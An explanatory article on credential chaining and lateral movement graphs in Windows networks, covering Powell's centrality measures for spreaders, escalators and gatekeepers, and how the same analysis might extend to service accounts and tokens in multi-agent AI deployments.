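# Credential-chaining graphs and gatekeeper accounts in multi-agent AI deployments

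## What are credential chaining and gatekeeper accounts?

Credential chaining is a way of moving through a computer network with stolen logins. An intruder takes a credential (a password, a key or anything else that proves an identity to a system) from one computer, uses it to enter another, takes the credentials there, and repeats the process. The credentials are genuine, so each login looks like ordinary use. Security researchers draw the possible moves as a graph, a set of points joined by arrows, and search it for points from which an intruder could get unusually far. A gatekeeper is a point on an unusually large share of the routes to a valuable target.

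The most important measures here come from Powell (2019), *The epidemiology of lateral movement*. The paper calculated, for a real Windows network, how far access spreads from each machine, how much extra access an intruder gains from a single step to a more privileged account, and which machines lie on paths to the most valuable targets. Powell's gatekeepers are computer systems, so the term "gatekeeper account" assumes a graph that also includes accounts as nodes. For software that shares accounts, the two kinds of graph can give quite different results.

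### Credentials and where they lie

Logging in involves authentication, which establishes who is making the request, and authorization, which determines what that party may do. Credentials support authentication. The *Glossary* of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a credential as the record that ties an identity to an authenticator, such as a password. People who study intrusions also call the password itself a credential. This broader sense is more useful for discussing chaining, because anything that gives access to the next machine can extend the chain.

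The glossary also separates long-term secrets, which let an attacker pose as someone until somebody resets them, from short-term secrets, which are useful only for a limited time. A token is a credential that a service issues to let its holder act with stated permissions, and it is usually a short-term secret.

Microsoft describes a service account as one that represents a non-human entity, such as an application. For example, a program that makes backups at night has to log in to the machines it copies when nobody is there to type a password, so it needs a credential it can fetch by itself. Windows stores the account passwords of services and scheduled tasks encrypted on disk, according to Microsoft's *Credentials processes in Windows authentication*, because they have to survive a restart.

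People also leave credentials behind. While someone has an active session, Windows holds their credentials in memory so that they can open shared files and mailboxes without retyping the password. A cached credential is one left in memory or storage after use, where someone else may take it. Powell calls what remains in memory and cache "credential residue". Somewhat confusingly, Windows also stores "cached password verifiers", which let a computer check a returning user while the network is down. Microsoft's *Cached and Stored Credentials Technical Overview* does not count these as credentials, because nobody can present them to another computer.

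### A three-step chain

A hypothetical office has four machines: a front-desk laptop, a file server, an accounts workstation and a payroll server. An intruder takes control of the laptop through a malicious email.

1. Whoever set up the laptop used an installation account, and its password is still on the machine. The same account has administrator rights on the file server, so the intruder can enter the file server.
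2. A technician is logged in to the file server to fix a fault. The technician's credential is in memory there, and it opens the accounts workstation.
3. The payroll manager is logged in at that workstation. The manager's credential opens the payroll server.

This can be drawn as a graph in which each machine is a point and an arrow runs from one machine to another if a credential available on the first opens the second. Powell defines the arrows this way, with the condition that the credential gives administrator rights on the second machine. The graph is directed, so an arrow from one machine to another doesn't imply an arrow back. For example, the laptop has an arrow to the file server, but nothing on the file server opens the laptop.

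A path is a series of arrows followed head to tail, like the three from the laptop to the payroll server. A point's reach is everything that paths from it lead to. The laptop reaches three machines, the file server two, the workstation one, and the payroll server none, because no arrow leaves it.

Now add the nightly backup. Its service account has rights on the payroll server, and its password sits on the file server, where the backup program runs. That makes a new arrow straight from the file server to the payroll server. Two paths now lead from the laptop to payroll, one of three steps and one of two, and the path with the fewest steps is the shortest path. The laptop's reach has not changed. It was three machines before the backup account existed and it is three machines now, so an auditor who looked only at reach would miss that payroll had come a step closer. (Fewest steps need not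 mean easiest, either. An intruder who does not know about the backup account may well take the long way round.)

### Permission lists and path graphs

The whole office fits in a small table.

| Account | Machines it may enter | Machine where its credential lies |
|---|---|---|
| Installation account | Front-desk laptop, file server | Front-desk laptop |
| Technician | File server, accounts workstation | File server |
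| Payroll manager | Accounts workstation, payroll server | Accounts workstation |
| Backup service account | File server, payroll server | File server |

The first two columns are a permission list that shows who may enter which machine. An auditor reading them would correctly conclude that only the payroll manager and the backup account may enter the payroll server, which is probably what the office intended. The connection between the front desk and payroll appears only with the last column, because an arrow runs from the machine where a credential is stored to every other machine that the credential opens.

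In 2015, John Lambert, a security engineer at Microsoft, summed up the contrast in the title *Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs*. His example starts from one server that hundreds of people log in to. Two of those people are administrators on two workstations, and on each workstation the intruder can take over the account of an administrator of the valuable target. Lambert concluded that every machine and account on such routes needs as much protection as the target itself. In the invented office, that would mean guarding the front-desk laptop as carefully as the payroll server, or removing arrows until the laptop no longer leads there.

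SpecterOps' *State of Attack Path Management* (2025) makes the same distinction between an "access graph" and an "attack graph". SpecterOps sells software for finding attack paths and so has an interest in the contrast, but the report makes it more precise. An access graph is a permission list drawn with arrows from users to groups to machines, while an attack graph adds the rule that control of a machine can bring control of whoever is logged in on it. In SpecterOps' example, an ordinary user account is three steps away from the top administrator group of a Windows network, through a group whose membership could be changed, an exposed login session and a badly set permission.

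The path graph is harder to keep up to date than a permission list, which changes when somebody edits a permission. The graph depends on the last column of the table, which changes whenever somebody logs in or out, so it may be wrong within hours. An arrow shows only that a credential is present and would work, not that anyone has taken it or that a theft would go unnoticed.

### Gatekeeper systems and gatekeeper accounts

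Both paths from the laptop to payroll run through the file server, so the file server is a gatekeeper in Powell's sense. If the accounts are also drawn as points, the laptop leads to the installation account, which leads to the file server, which leads to the technician and the backup account, and so on. The file server is still on every route, but so is the installation account, which makes it a gatekeeper account. The office can watch the file server more closely, or it can close both routes by withdrawing the installation account's rights there. Withdrawing the backup account would close only the short route.

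Including accounts in the graph is not unusual. Lambert's example has both users and machines, and Powell's method starts with a graph of accounts, groups and machines, then reduces it to machines alone. However, Powell calculates the gatekeeper scores after that reduction, and the scores differ between the two graphs. Each step between machines becomes two arrows when an account is placed between them, so the three-step chain is six arrows long.

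The difference grows when machines share an account. Suppose the office expands and thirty servers run backups under the same account. Each server stores the account's password on its disk and accepts logins from that account. In a graph of machines alone, each server has an arrow to the other twenty-nine and another to payroll, for a total of 900 arrows. No single server stands out as a gatekeeper to payroll, because each has its own direct arrow. If the graph also includes accounts as points, thirty arrows lead from the servers to the shared account, and thirty-one lead from the account to the servers and payroll. Every server's route to payroll then passes through that account.

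### What an AI fleet is made of

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program around it, called the agent runtime, turns some of that text into actions. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which a user sends a message to the runtime, the runtime forwards the conversation to the model, the model produces a tool call (a structured request, for instance to read a file or query a database), and the runtime carries it out. The runtime, rather than the model, therefore logs in to other systems. In the *aiAuthZ* design, it does so with a service token that represents the runtime and never the user.

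An AI fleet is a set of such agents run by one organisation, often on shared tools and accounts. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, divide these deployments into five layers:

- the human user, whose request starts the work;
- the operator, the organisation that configures the agents and provides their credentials;
- an orchestrator agent, which splits the task up and hands out the pieces;
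- sub-agents, which work on the pieces and may have credentials of their own;
- the tool endpoints, such as databases, file systems and web services.

Delegation means letting another party act with some of one's authority, and a fleet does it at almost every layer. Surapani and colleagues point out that an action can involve four different parties: the one that chooses it, the user who wanted the task done, the program that holds the credential and the service that receives the request. In the office example, one person, the payroll manager, wanted the work done, chose the actions and owned the login.

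Many agents get their tools through a tool server, a program that offers tools to agents over a standard connection. The best-known standard is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. In MCP, the AI application is called a host, and it creates one client for each server it connects to. A local server runs on the same machine as the host and typically serves one client, while a remote server typically serves many. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. A separate protocol, Google's A2A, links agents to each other. *AI Identity* (2026) describes MCP and A2A as covering the two most common connections that agents make.

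Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the July 2026 specification, makes authorization between a client and a tool server optional. If a remote server uses it, the client first obtains an access token for a stated set of permissions, and the server must refuse any token that has expired or was meant for a different server. Local servers are supposed to take credentials from their environment instead, meaning the settings of the machine or process they run in. These rules don't cover how a tool server logs in to the system behind it.

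Suppose an employee asks the office's new pay assistant about a missing bonus. The orchestrator passes the question to a sub-agent, which calls a payroll tool on a remote MCP server, and that server looks up the answer on the payroll server. This process may involve the employee's own login, the runtime's service token, an access token for the MCP server, and a service account for the payroll server. Only the service account may appear in the payroll server's records. If ten other agents use the same tool, the same account appears for all of them, regardless of who asked or why.

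Credentials can also be left behind in more places in such a system. An ordinary application keeps a secret in a dedicated store and a few trusted processes. According to *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), an agent adds a lasting conversation, retrieved documents, execution traces, messages between agents, and output that users can see. A credential that enters the model's context may be copied into any of these. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes systems that keep service credentials away from agents by having an intermediary hold them. One of these, MiniScope, passes on an agent's requests without exposing a reusable credential to it. An intruder who took over such an agent would find no credential to steal, but might still be able to act through the intermediary while controlling the agent. It is not obvious whether that deserves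 an arrow on a credential graph, since Powell's arrows require a credential that is available on the machine.

Organisations are already using agents, increasingly in mission-critical environments, according to joint guidance that CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, issued in May with its Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts. As of February, NIST, the US standards agency, had only a draft concept paper on how agents should identify themselves and receive authority, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). Credential graphs already exist, and they ought to expose problems such as a service account with too many users. But Powell built the measures from administrator rights and login sessions, which are different from a token that lets a program read one folder for an hour. It is unclear whether an auditor can learn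 anything reliable about agents from measures built for people logging in to Windows machines.

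## How do the enterprise measures of reach and escalation liability work?

Powell developed the measures on one working Windows network, in two stages. The first stage covers only standing permissions, the administrator rights that accounts have whether or not anyone is logged in. The second adds the credentials that people leave on machines when they log in. With standing permissions alone, an intruder could reach very little of the network, but with the leftover credentials, an intruder could reach most of it from some machines in a single step.

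### The graph of local administrators

A local administrator is an account that can change settings and do other restricted jobs on a particular machine. Windows machines generally have a built-in one, and the owner's account is often another. Some of these accounts also have administrator rights on other machines, either directly or through a group. If a support group has administrator rights on forty machines, so does every account in the group, including any that someone added years ago and forgot.

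Powell listed the accounts on each machine, followed both kinds of rights, and drew an arrow wherever an account belonging to one machine was an administrator on another. Each machine keeps the credentials of its local accounts permanently, so these arrows don't change as people log in and out.

The network's directory listed 3,791 machines, some of which Powell merged. One person's machines, such as a desktop, a travel laptop and a retired machine still listed in the directory, became a single point. So did groups of similar machines, such as the nodes of a computing cluster, if they had the same arrows in and out. That left 3,389 points and 8,747 arrows. Because of the merging, a system that leads to 80 points may lead to more than 80 machines.

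An intruder would not get far on this graph. Of the 3,389 points, 889 have no arrows at all. The rest form one large piece if the direction of the arrows is ignored, but an intruder has to follow the arrows, and from the average point they lead to only 2.9 others. The longest path is five steps. Two machines in the middle each accept logins from 1,853 others, but arrows into a machine don't help an intruder leave it. Powell did notice that removing one point would break off about a fifth of the large piece, which suggested that a few systems were much better connected than the average. The measures of reach are a way of finding those systems.

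### The intruder as an infection

Powell modeled the intruder using the simplest contagion model from epidemiology, the SI model, in which everyone is either susceptible or infected and nobody recovers. A machine counts as infected once the intruder has access to it. The infection starts on one machine and follows an arrow to a machine it has not yet reached, chosen at random if there are several. When it can reach no new machines, Powell restarts it on another machine, and repeats this until every machine has been infected at least once.

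The model assumes that every attempt succeeds and that nobody notices, so the intruder never loses a machine. The infection also spreads to one machine at a time, unlike a computer worm that attacks many at once, because Powell thought this was closer to how a human intruder behaves.

Because the simulation assumes that every arrow works and nobody catches the intruder, the machines infected from a given start are the ones that the arrows lead to. Powell points out that the record of infections is then the same as the original graph. So the measures of reach describe the shape of the graph, and one could calculate them without simulating infection. (The simulation matters more in the search for gatekeepers, where Powell lets defenders detect the intruder.) Powell assumed that theft always succeeds and goes unnoticed in order to isolate the effect of who has access to what. A high score means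 that an intruder could go a long way from a system, but it does not measure how likely that is.

### Five measures of reach

Powell uses the term "spreader" for a system that gives access to an unusually large part of the network, and scores every system on five measures to find spreaders. *Zoo of Centralities* (Shvydun, 2025), an encyclopedia of such measures, describes more than 300 ways to score a point by its position in a network.

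The invented office from the previous section is small enough to score by hand. The laptop leads to the file server. The file server leads to the accounts workstation and, through the backup account, to the payroll server. The accounts workstation also leads to the payroll server.

| Machine | Descendants | Eccentricity | Betweenness, shortest paths only | Betweenness, all paths equal | Katz, α = ½ | Katz, α = 1 |
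|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front-desk laptop | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.125 | 5 |
| File server | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.25 | 4 |
| Accounts workstation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Payroll server | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The number of descendants is the plain count of everything that the arrows lead to, at any distance:

$$|V_{\text{desc}}(v)| = \text{the number of points that a path from } v \text{ can reach}$$

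This is reach as the previous section defined it. Shvydun divides it by the number of other points, so that networks of different sizes can be compared, and lists the result as "local reaching centrality". A system with 80 descendants in Powell's first graph reaches about 2.4% of the network. The count is the same whether those 80 are one step away or at the end of a long chain.

Eccentricity measures the length of the chain. Powell defines it as the longest walk possible from a point, which is a slightly awkward definition, because a walk may pass through the same point again and again. If the graph has a loop, the longest walk never ends. The more usual definition takes the shortest path to each descendant and keeps the longest of these distances:

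$$\epsilon(v) = \max_{s}\, d(v,s)$$

Here d(v,s) is the number of steps on the shortest path from v to s, and s ranges over the descendants of v. The two definitions disagree even in the office, where the laptop scores 3 by the longest walk and 2 by the usual definition. Powell's results almost certainly use the usual definition, because the longest distance in the later graph with live sessions is seven steps. That graph has more than half a million arrows and must be full of loops, so its longest walk would have no limit.

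Powell cares about long chains because they end at machines that may be unrelated to the first, and unrelated machines tend to hold unrelated data. But eccentricity doesn't measure how many machines are at the far end, so a machine at the head of a single chain of five others scores higher than one that gives direct access to a thousand.

Descendants and eccentricity both treat a system as a starting point. A system can also matter because it lies between others. The traditional measure of this is betweenness, the share of shortest paths between other points that pass through the system. In the office, the accounts workstation has a traditional betweenness of zero because the backup account offers a shorter route to payroll, but an intruder may still take the longer route through the workstation.

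Estrada, Higham and Hatano (2009), in *Communicability Betweenness in Complex Networks*, proposed a measure that counts the longer routes too, but gives them less weight:

$$\omega(v)=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{s,t}\frac{G^{v}_{st}}{G_{st}}, \qquad G_{st}=\sum_{k}\frac{W^{(k)}_{st}}{k!}$$

W is the number of walks of k steps from s to t. The superscript v restricts the count to walks that pass through v, and C is the number of pairs, which scales the result to between 0 and 1. Each walk has a weight of 1/k!, which shrinks quickly (1, 1/2, 1/6, 1/24), so long walks count for almost nothing. From the laptop to the payroll server, the two-step route has a weight of 1/2 and the three-step route through the workstation has a weight of 1/6. The workstation therefore gets a quarter of the total for that pair.

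Powell drops the weights because, he argues, an infection will spread along any available route, and this raises the workstation's share for the pair to a half. The difference can be large. Estrada and colleagues tested their measure on two tightly linked groups of twelve points, joined by a short chain and a long one. The middle of the long chain scored close to zero, although that chain is one of only two routes between the groups. Without the weights it would score much higher, which seems right for an intruder who has no map of the network and plenty of time.

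However, the factorials also keep the sum finite. A graph with a loop has infinitely many walks, so the total has no limit if they all count equally. Powell's version works only if it leaves out routes that visit the same point twice or stops at a maximum length, and Powell does not say which. Estrada and colleagues also defined the measure only for connected networks, where every pair of points has a route between them. Most pairs in Powell's first graph have no route, so the calculation has to skip them.

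The fourth measure is Katz centrality, which gives every point a score of 1 plus a fraction α of the score of each point it leads to:

$$e_K(v) = 1 + \alpha \sum_{s\,:\,v\to s} e_K(s)$$

Those scores include a fraction of the scores one step further on, so the formula covers the whole chain. *Comparing Probabilistic Influence-Spreading Centralities to Commonly-Used Centrality Measures* (Luhtala, Kuikka and Kaski, 2026) writes the same formula as a count of walks, in which each walk of k steps adds α to the power k. With α at one half, the file server in the office scores higher than the laptop, even though the laptop reaches the file server and everything beyond it. The laptop scores higher when α is 1.

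Powell did not want distance to count against a system and so set α as high as possible, at 1/λ₁. Here λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the grid of ones and zeros that records the arrows, and is roughly the factor by which the number of walks grows with each extra step. As Luhtala and colleagues explain, α has to stay below 1/λ₁ because the sum otherwise fails to settle on a finite value. Powell's setting is exactly at the limit, so the calculation presumably used a number just under it. (The office has no loops and therefore no limit, which is why α can be 1 there.)

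Luhtala and colleagues also explain the choice of Katz over eigenvector centrality, a better-known related measure with no starting score of 1. In a network where many points have no path back to them, eigenvector scores can fall to zero and reduce the scores of neighbouring points to zero as well. This would happen often in Powell's first graph, which consists of many small trees.

Katz centrality is sensitive to branching, which the first three measures can miss. For example, one machine might open a single machine that opens three more, while another opens two machines that each open one more. If nothing leads into either starting machine, both have four descendants, the same eccentricity and zero betweenness. Leaving out the initial 1, the first has a Katz score of α + 3α² and the second has 2α + 2α², which is larger whenever α is below 1. Powell uses a similar pair of trees and suggests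 that outer machines with a common neighbour are more likely to hold similar data. The two scores are equal when α is 1, so they differ only because of the discount for distance, which is a little odd because Powell tried to minimise that discount.

Collective influence comes from a different problem. Morone and Makse (2015), in *Influence maximization in complex networks through optimal percolation*, looked for the smallest set of points whose removal would break a network into pieces. They scored each point as follows:

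$$\mathrm{CI}_\ell(v) = (k(v)-1)\sum_{s\,\in\,\partial \mathrm{Ball}(v,\ell)} (k(s)-1)$$

In this formula, k is a point's number of links, and the sum covers every point exactly ℓ steps away. A point with few links can therefore outrank a hub if the points at that distance have many links. For example, a point with three links scores 2 × 200 = 400 if ten points with 21 links each are ℓ steps away. A hub with 30 links scores 29 × 10 = 290 if ten points with two links each are at that distance.

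Morone and Makse found that many Twitter users with a lot of contacts had only a mild effect on the network, partly because such users were clustered together. They removed users in order of collective influence until no large connected group remained. Removing the same number by simpler rankings, such as the number of contacts, left between 30% and 70% of the network connected.

Powell uses collective influence to find systems that could carry an intruder between well-connected regions. Morone and Makse worked with links that run both ways, but Powell's run one way, so Powell suggests counting only a system's outgoing arrows. Powell also sets ℓ to the longest distance in the network, five steps, so as not to discount long paths. But no system is more than two steps along the arrows from the one that scored highest. If Powell measured distance that way, there was nothing five steps away to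 add up, and the score should be zero. Perhaps the calculation ignored the direction of the arrows when measuring distance, or used a smaller ℓ. Because the method is not entirely clear, the collective influence scores are harder to check than the others.

### How Powell picked out 56 spreaders

Each system has five scores, and there is no obvious point at which a score becomes worrying. Most systems score low, a few score far higher, and none of the common statistical curves fits the scores well. Powell put the five scores on a common scale, treated them as coordinates in a five-dimensional space, and looked for systems that were far from most of the others.

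The algorithm for this is DBSCAN, a density-based clustering method that groups points lying close together and labels the rest as outliers. It needs two settings, a distance and a minimum number of neighbours, which Powell set at 20. A system with at least 20 systems within that distance, counting itself, is in the core of a cluster. A system with fewer than 20 is on the cluster's edge if it lies within the distance of a core system, and is otherwise an outlier. To choose the distance, one usually plots the distances from each system to its 20th or so nearest neighbour in increasing order and takes the value where the curve bends sharply upwards.

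Powell found 56 outliers, about one system in sixty. The minimum number of neighbours has no correct value, and Powell says it should depend on how many outliers the defenders want and how much risk they'll accept. A more cautious organisation could therefore have got a longer shortlist from the same network.

The method also looks for unusual systems, so it can miss dangerous ones that have similar scores. If twenty systems had very wide access and nearly identical scores, they would form their own cluster and none would be an outlier. Merging similar machines beforehand makes this less likely, but Powell merged machines only if they belonged to the same user or their arrows matched exactly.

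The five measures overlap, as Powell acknowledges. Luhtala and colleagues compared several measures on four online social networks and nine artificial ones, in which each arrow passes on influence with some probability. Adding up the strengths of a point's outgoing arrows gave much the same results as fully calculating how far its influence spreads, particularly when the probabilities were low. In Powell's model, however, every arrow works every time, so long chains matter as much as they possibly can, and just counting arrows may not be enough for an auditor.

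Powell tried one simpler approach from epidemic research, looking for spreaders in the most densely linked core of the network. The core contained four systems, none of which was among the influential spreaders.

Two of the outliers show why one measure is not enough. The system with the highest collective influence and the system with the highest Katz centrality each have exactly 80 descendants, so an auditor who ranked systems by descendants alone would treat them as equals. But they reach those descendants mostly through different arrows. The system with the highest collective influence opens 73 directly and the other seven at the second step, while the one with the highest Katz centrality opens only 26 directly and needs up to five steps to reach the other 54.

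The two systems need different fixes. The first has broad access that is visible on a permission list. Powell suggests replacing its local account with a network account, whose credential would be on the machine only during a session. In the second, no single account has an alarming amount of access, and the problem is the whole sequence. Powell divided this system's descendants into two groups with as few arrows as possible between them, and found that withdrawing three permissions would cut the links between them.

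All the outliers were among the network's nearly 2,000 workstations, so an intruder who got in by sending a malicious email to a random workstation user would land on a spreader about 3% of the time.

### Adding live sessions

The first graph leaves out the most powerful accounts, those of network-level administrators. These accounts don't belong to any one machine, and the network normally stores their credentials only in a central database. An ordinary machine obtains one of these credentials when the administrator logs in to it.

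Only some logins leave a reusable credential on the machine. Logging in at the keyboard does, because the credential stays in memory during the session. Opening a shared folder on a server is a background login, which usually leaves nothing on the server that would give access to another machine. Remote desktop sessions are more of a problem because the user may want to open files or services elsewhere from the remote machine, which must then prove whom it is acting for. Windows calls this delegation, and it often requires the user's credentials to be present on the remote machine. About 70% of the systems with live sessions in Powell's data had at least one remote login of this kind.

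Powell collected seven days of records of administrators logging in and out and machines restarting, and worked out from the type of each login where usable credentials remained. Each of these machines then got an arrow to every machine on which the logged-in person was an administrator. (A session that began before that week would be missing.)

Only 362 systems, about a tenth of the network, had such credentials on them, yet the number of arrows rose from 8,747 to 547,334 and the mean number of descendants rose from 2.9 to 373. Roughly 98% of the arrows in the combined graph therefore exist only because of logins, an average of about 1,500 for each of the 362 systems.

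This is why cached credentials are so important to the method. The administrators' rights did not change when Powell added the sessions, so a review of permissions would have found nothing new, but their credentials were now on machines where an intruder might find them. Powell treats this as a question of who may log in where and when, since top-level administrators sometimes need to work on ordinary workstations.

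The mean of 373 is a misleading description of a typical system. The mean would be about the same if a tenth of the systems led to nearly everything and the rest led almost nowhere. Powell's other figures also suggest that reach was uneven. Only 35 of roughly 2,000 local administrator accounts could reach any of the 362 live sessions, and together they could reach only 23. An intruder who landed on a random workstation would probably be stuck there, which Powell takes as a sign that the local accounts were well configured.

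Of the 35 workstations that could reach a session, 14 (40%) were on the list of spreaders, although spreaders made up only 3% of all workstations. Powell had found the spreaders using the first graph, without any information about sessions, so the overlap is some evidence that the five measures pick out systems an intruder would want.

### Measuring escalation liability

Organizations with large Windows networks often divide their administrators into tiers. In Microsoft's version, domain administrators have the broadest access and are at the top, and the administrators of servers and workstations are below them. If a top administrator logs in to a machine that a lower administrator can also enter, an intruder who has the lower administrator's credential needs to steal only one more to gain the top administrator's access.

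Powell searched the combined graph for pairs of systems one step apart, both with live sessions, where the session on the second belonged to an account with more access. The first system in such a pair is an escalator. Its escalation liability is the number of new systems that the step makes reachable, which Powell calculated in two ways.

For an intruder who knows where the privileged sessions are, the relevant number is the best single step:

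$$\Delta|N(u)|_{\max} = \max_{v}\,|N(v)\setminus N(u)|$$

N(u) is the set of systems that u opens directly, and the backslash means "leaving out". For each neighbour v, the formula counts the systems that v opens directly but u does not, then keeps the largest count.

An intruder without that knowledge picks a neighbour at random, so Powell averages the gain over all of them, where k_out(u) is the number of systems that u opens directly:

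$$\overline{\Delta|N(u)|} = \frac{\sum_{v\in N(u)}|N(v)\setminus N(u)|}{k_{\text{out}}(u)}$$

In Powell's example, an administrator's session on one system opens 22 others. On one of those 22, a more privileged administrator has a session that opens 2,450. The largest gain from a single step is 2,429 systems, because 21 of the 2,450 were already open to the intruder. The average gain is 110.

The average of 110 is almost exactly 2,429 divided by 22, so the other 21 neighbours contribute practically nothing. An intruder moving to a random neighbour would have a 1 in 22 chance of gaining 2,429 systems and would otherwise gain almost none. The average is still useful for ranking escalators, but an auditor has to compare it with the maximum to see whether the liability is spread over many neighbours or comes from a single one.

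Both formulas measure how much access an intruder gains by moving to another machine, so adding a direct route to a machine can lower the score even though it makes that machine easier to reach. Before the office set up its backup account, an intruder on the file server could open only the accounts workstation, and moving there gave access to one new machine, the payroll server. The backup account lets the intruder open the payroll server directly from the file server. Moving to the workstation now gains nothing, so the file server's escalation liability has fallen from one to zero. The formulas also count every machine equally, so gaining access to the machine that runs the payroll scores the same as gaining access to one that runs a printer.

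Powell found 348 escalators, leading to 295 sessions with higher privileges. Since only 362 systems had live sessions, nearly all of them were one step away from a more powerful account. Looking for outliers was not useful this time, because most of the escalators had a large liability and many gave access to more than 1,000 new systems.

Domain administrators were also exposed. They had 35 live sessions, and 149 escalators were one step from at least one of those sessions. Seventy-eight of these escalators were workstations, so a malicious email to a random workstation user had about a 4% chance of putting the intruder one step from the highest privileges on the network.

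Powell then sorted the results by account, which made the cause easier to see. Almost all top administrators had logged in to systems below their tier, most often to systems that one group of lower administrators could also enter. An intruder with an account from that group could gain access to about 3,000 systems in one step. Some practice was good, as most groups of administrators had stayed out of one particular group's tier. A defender could deal with the worst cases by staggering logins so that accounts in different tiers never have live sessions one step apart.

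### Two simulated countermeasures

Defenders can use such a graph to test a security policy before they adopt it, by deleting the arrows the policy would remove and recalculating the measures. Powell did this for two policies, one for each stage of the method. The number of points varies slightly because changing the arrows also changes which machines are similar enough to merge.

| Graph | Points | Arrows | Mean direct connections | Mean descendants | Longest distance |
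|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local administrators | 3,389 | 8,747 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 5 |
| Local administrators, remote logins by local accounts barred | 3,514 | 6,590 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
| With live sessions | 3,601 | 547,334 | 152 | 373 | 7 |
| With live sessions, credentials protected in remote sessions | 3,578 | 431,401 | 121 | 270 | 6 |

The first policy bars local accounts from logging in to other machines. Powell modelled it by removing every right an account held directly and keeping those it held through groups. This cut about a quarter of the arrows and broke up the long chains. The system with the highest Katz centrality went from 80 descendants to 3, and its eccentricity fell from 5 to 1. The system with the highest collective influence kept 67 of its 80 descendants and the same eccentricity, so most of its access must have come through groups.

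Powell concludes that the number of descendants fell by up to 97%, which is correct for the most improved spreaders, but the mean fell by about a third. The outlier search still found 13 systems, although they were much less extreme than the original 56.

The second policy protects credentials in remote sessions with a Windows feature called Remote Credential Guard. The user's computer keeps the credential, and when the remote machine needs to open something else on the user's behalf, it sends the request back to the user's computer. Powell assumed that every machine on the network had the feature and redrew the arrows based on the credentials each type of login would then leave behind.

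The number of escalators fell from 348 to 262. About a third of the most serious ones, those that gained roughly 2,800 systems or more, disappeared. Domain administrators' sessions with exposed credentials dropped from 35 to 25, and the escalators one step away from them dropped from 149 to 94. These are useful improvements, but the average system still had 270 descendants. Under Powell's rules, a background login such as opening a shared folder still leaves a usable credential on the computer where it starts. Powell also notes that an intruder can sometimes act through an open session even if it leaves no credential to steal.

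Most of the systems that benefited were servers. The chance of reaching an escalator by sending a malicious email to a workstation user stayed the same.

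## How are gatekeepers found on the graph?

Powell's spreaders and escalators are good starting points for an intruder. Gatekeepers are accounts an intruder passes through on the way to something valuable. The search for them therefore starts from a list of targets, such as a mail server, shared files or the live sessions of top administrators, and works backwards along the arrows. Defenders who first notice an intruder at a target may be too late, so Powell aims to catch the intruder a step or two earlier.

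### Points that every path crosses

In the strict sense, a gatekeeper is a point that lies on every path between at least one pair of other points (Easley and Kleinberg, 2010, *Networks, Crowds, and Markets*). In the invented office, the accounts workstation was a gatekeeper because the only path from the file server to the payroll server ran through it. It stopped being one when the office set up the backup account, which opened a direct route.

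Easley and Kleinberg also define a "local gatekeeper", which only needs two neighbours that aren't linked to each other. A defender can check this without seeing the whole graph, but it doesn't prove much, because a longer route may connect the two neighbours.

Sims and Gilles (2016), in *Middlemen and Contestation in Directed Networks*, extend the strict definition to graphs with arrows, where a point can control every path from one machine to another but none of the paths back. They call such a point a middleman. To find one, they delete a point and count how many pairs of other points have lost their connection:

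$$\text{brokerage}(v)=\sum_{u\neq v}\big(|S(u)|-|S_{-v}(u)|\big)-|P(v)|$$

Here S(u) is the set of points that u leads to, S₋ᵥ(u) is what remains of that set after the deletion, and P(v) is the set of points that lead to v. Every point that used to reach v loses v itself, and the last term keeps that loss from being counted. In the office, deleting the file server cuts the laptop off from the workstation and payroll, so the file server's brokerage is 2. Deleting the workstation doesn't cut any point off from anything else, so its brokerage is 0.

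Sims and Gilles prove that a point lying between others is a middleman unless other points can take over all of its connections. This may take several points, each covering some of the connections, so it is hard to tell by eye whether a system in a large network is avoidable.

Powell found the strict definition too rigid, since a system either is a gatekeeper or isn't. It would also probably find little on a network with so many arrows. Once Powell had added the live sessions, the most damaging deletion broke off only about 2% of the largest piece, compared with about a fifth before. (Both figures ignore the direction of the arrows and cover the whole network, so there could still be strict gatekeepers in front of a particular target.)

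### Counting shortest paths

Powell's looser definition is based on betweenness, the measure from the previous section, but counts only paths that end at a target:

$$b(v)=\sum_{s}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}}\frac{n^{v}_{st}}{g_{st}}$$

T is the set of targets, and s ranges over the systems that can reach them. For each pair of s and t, g is the number of shortest paths from s to t, and n is the number that pass through v. If there are four shortest paths from a laptop to a target and one of them passes through v, that pair adds a quarter to v's score. Gatekeepers are the systems with unusually high scores, which Powell finds with the same outlier search as before.

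A strict gatekeeper between s and t always gets the full 1 for that pair, because it is on every path and therefore on every shortest one. But a system that can be bypassed also gets the full 1 if every path around it is longer. *Networks, Crowds, and Markets* uses a separate word, "pivotal", for a point that is on every shortest path between two others.

The choice of nodes affects the scores here too. On a graph of machines alone, the thirty servers that share a backup account in the expanded office all score zero. If the account is also a node, it scores 30.

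It is reasonable to assume that an intruder who has a map of the network will take a shortest path. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022) gives the usual reason, that fewer steps mean fewer chances to fail or be detected. Powell makes the same assumption for an intruder who knows where the targets are, and suggests a measure that includes longer paths for one who doesn't. Shortest-path measures leave out any path even one step longer than the shortest. *A measure of betweenness centrality based on random walks* criticises shortest-path betweenness for ignoring other paths "no matter how closely competitive they are".

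A high score therefore doesn't make a system unavoidable, and an avoidable system can even score higher than an unavoidable one. Sims and Gilles give an example in which three middlemen each score 4 on ordinary betweenness and two points that are not middlemen each score 6. One network that produces these scores has three laptops that each open their own server, three servers that each open the same two gateways, and two gateways that each open the same two databases. A laptop can't reach a database without its own server, but it can use either gateway. The gateways still score higher because each is on half of the shortest paths from the six laptops and servers to the databases.

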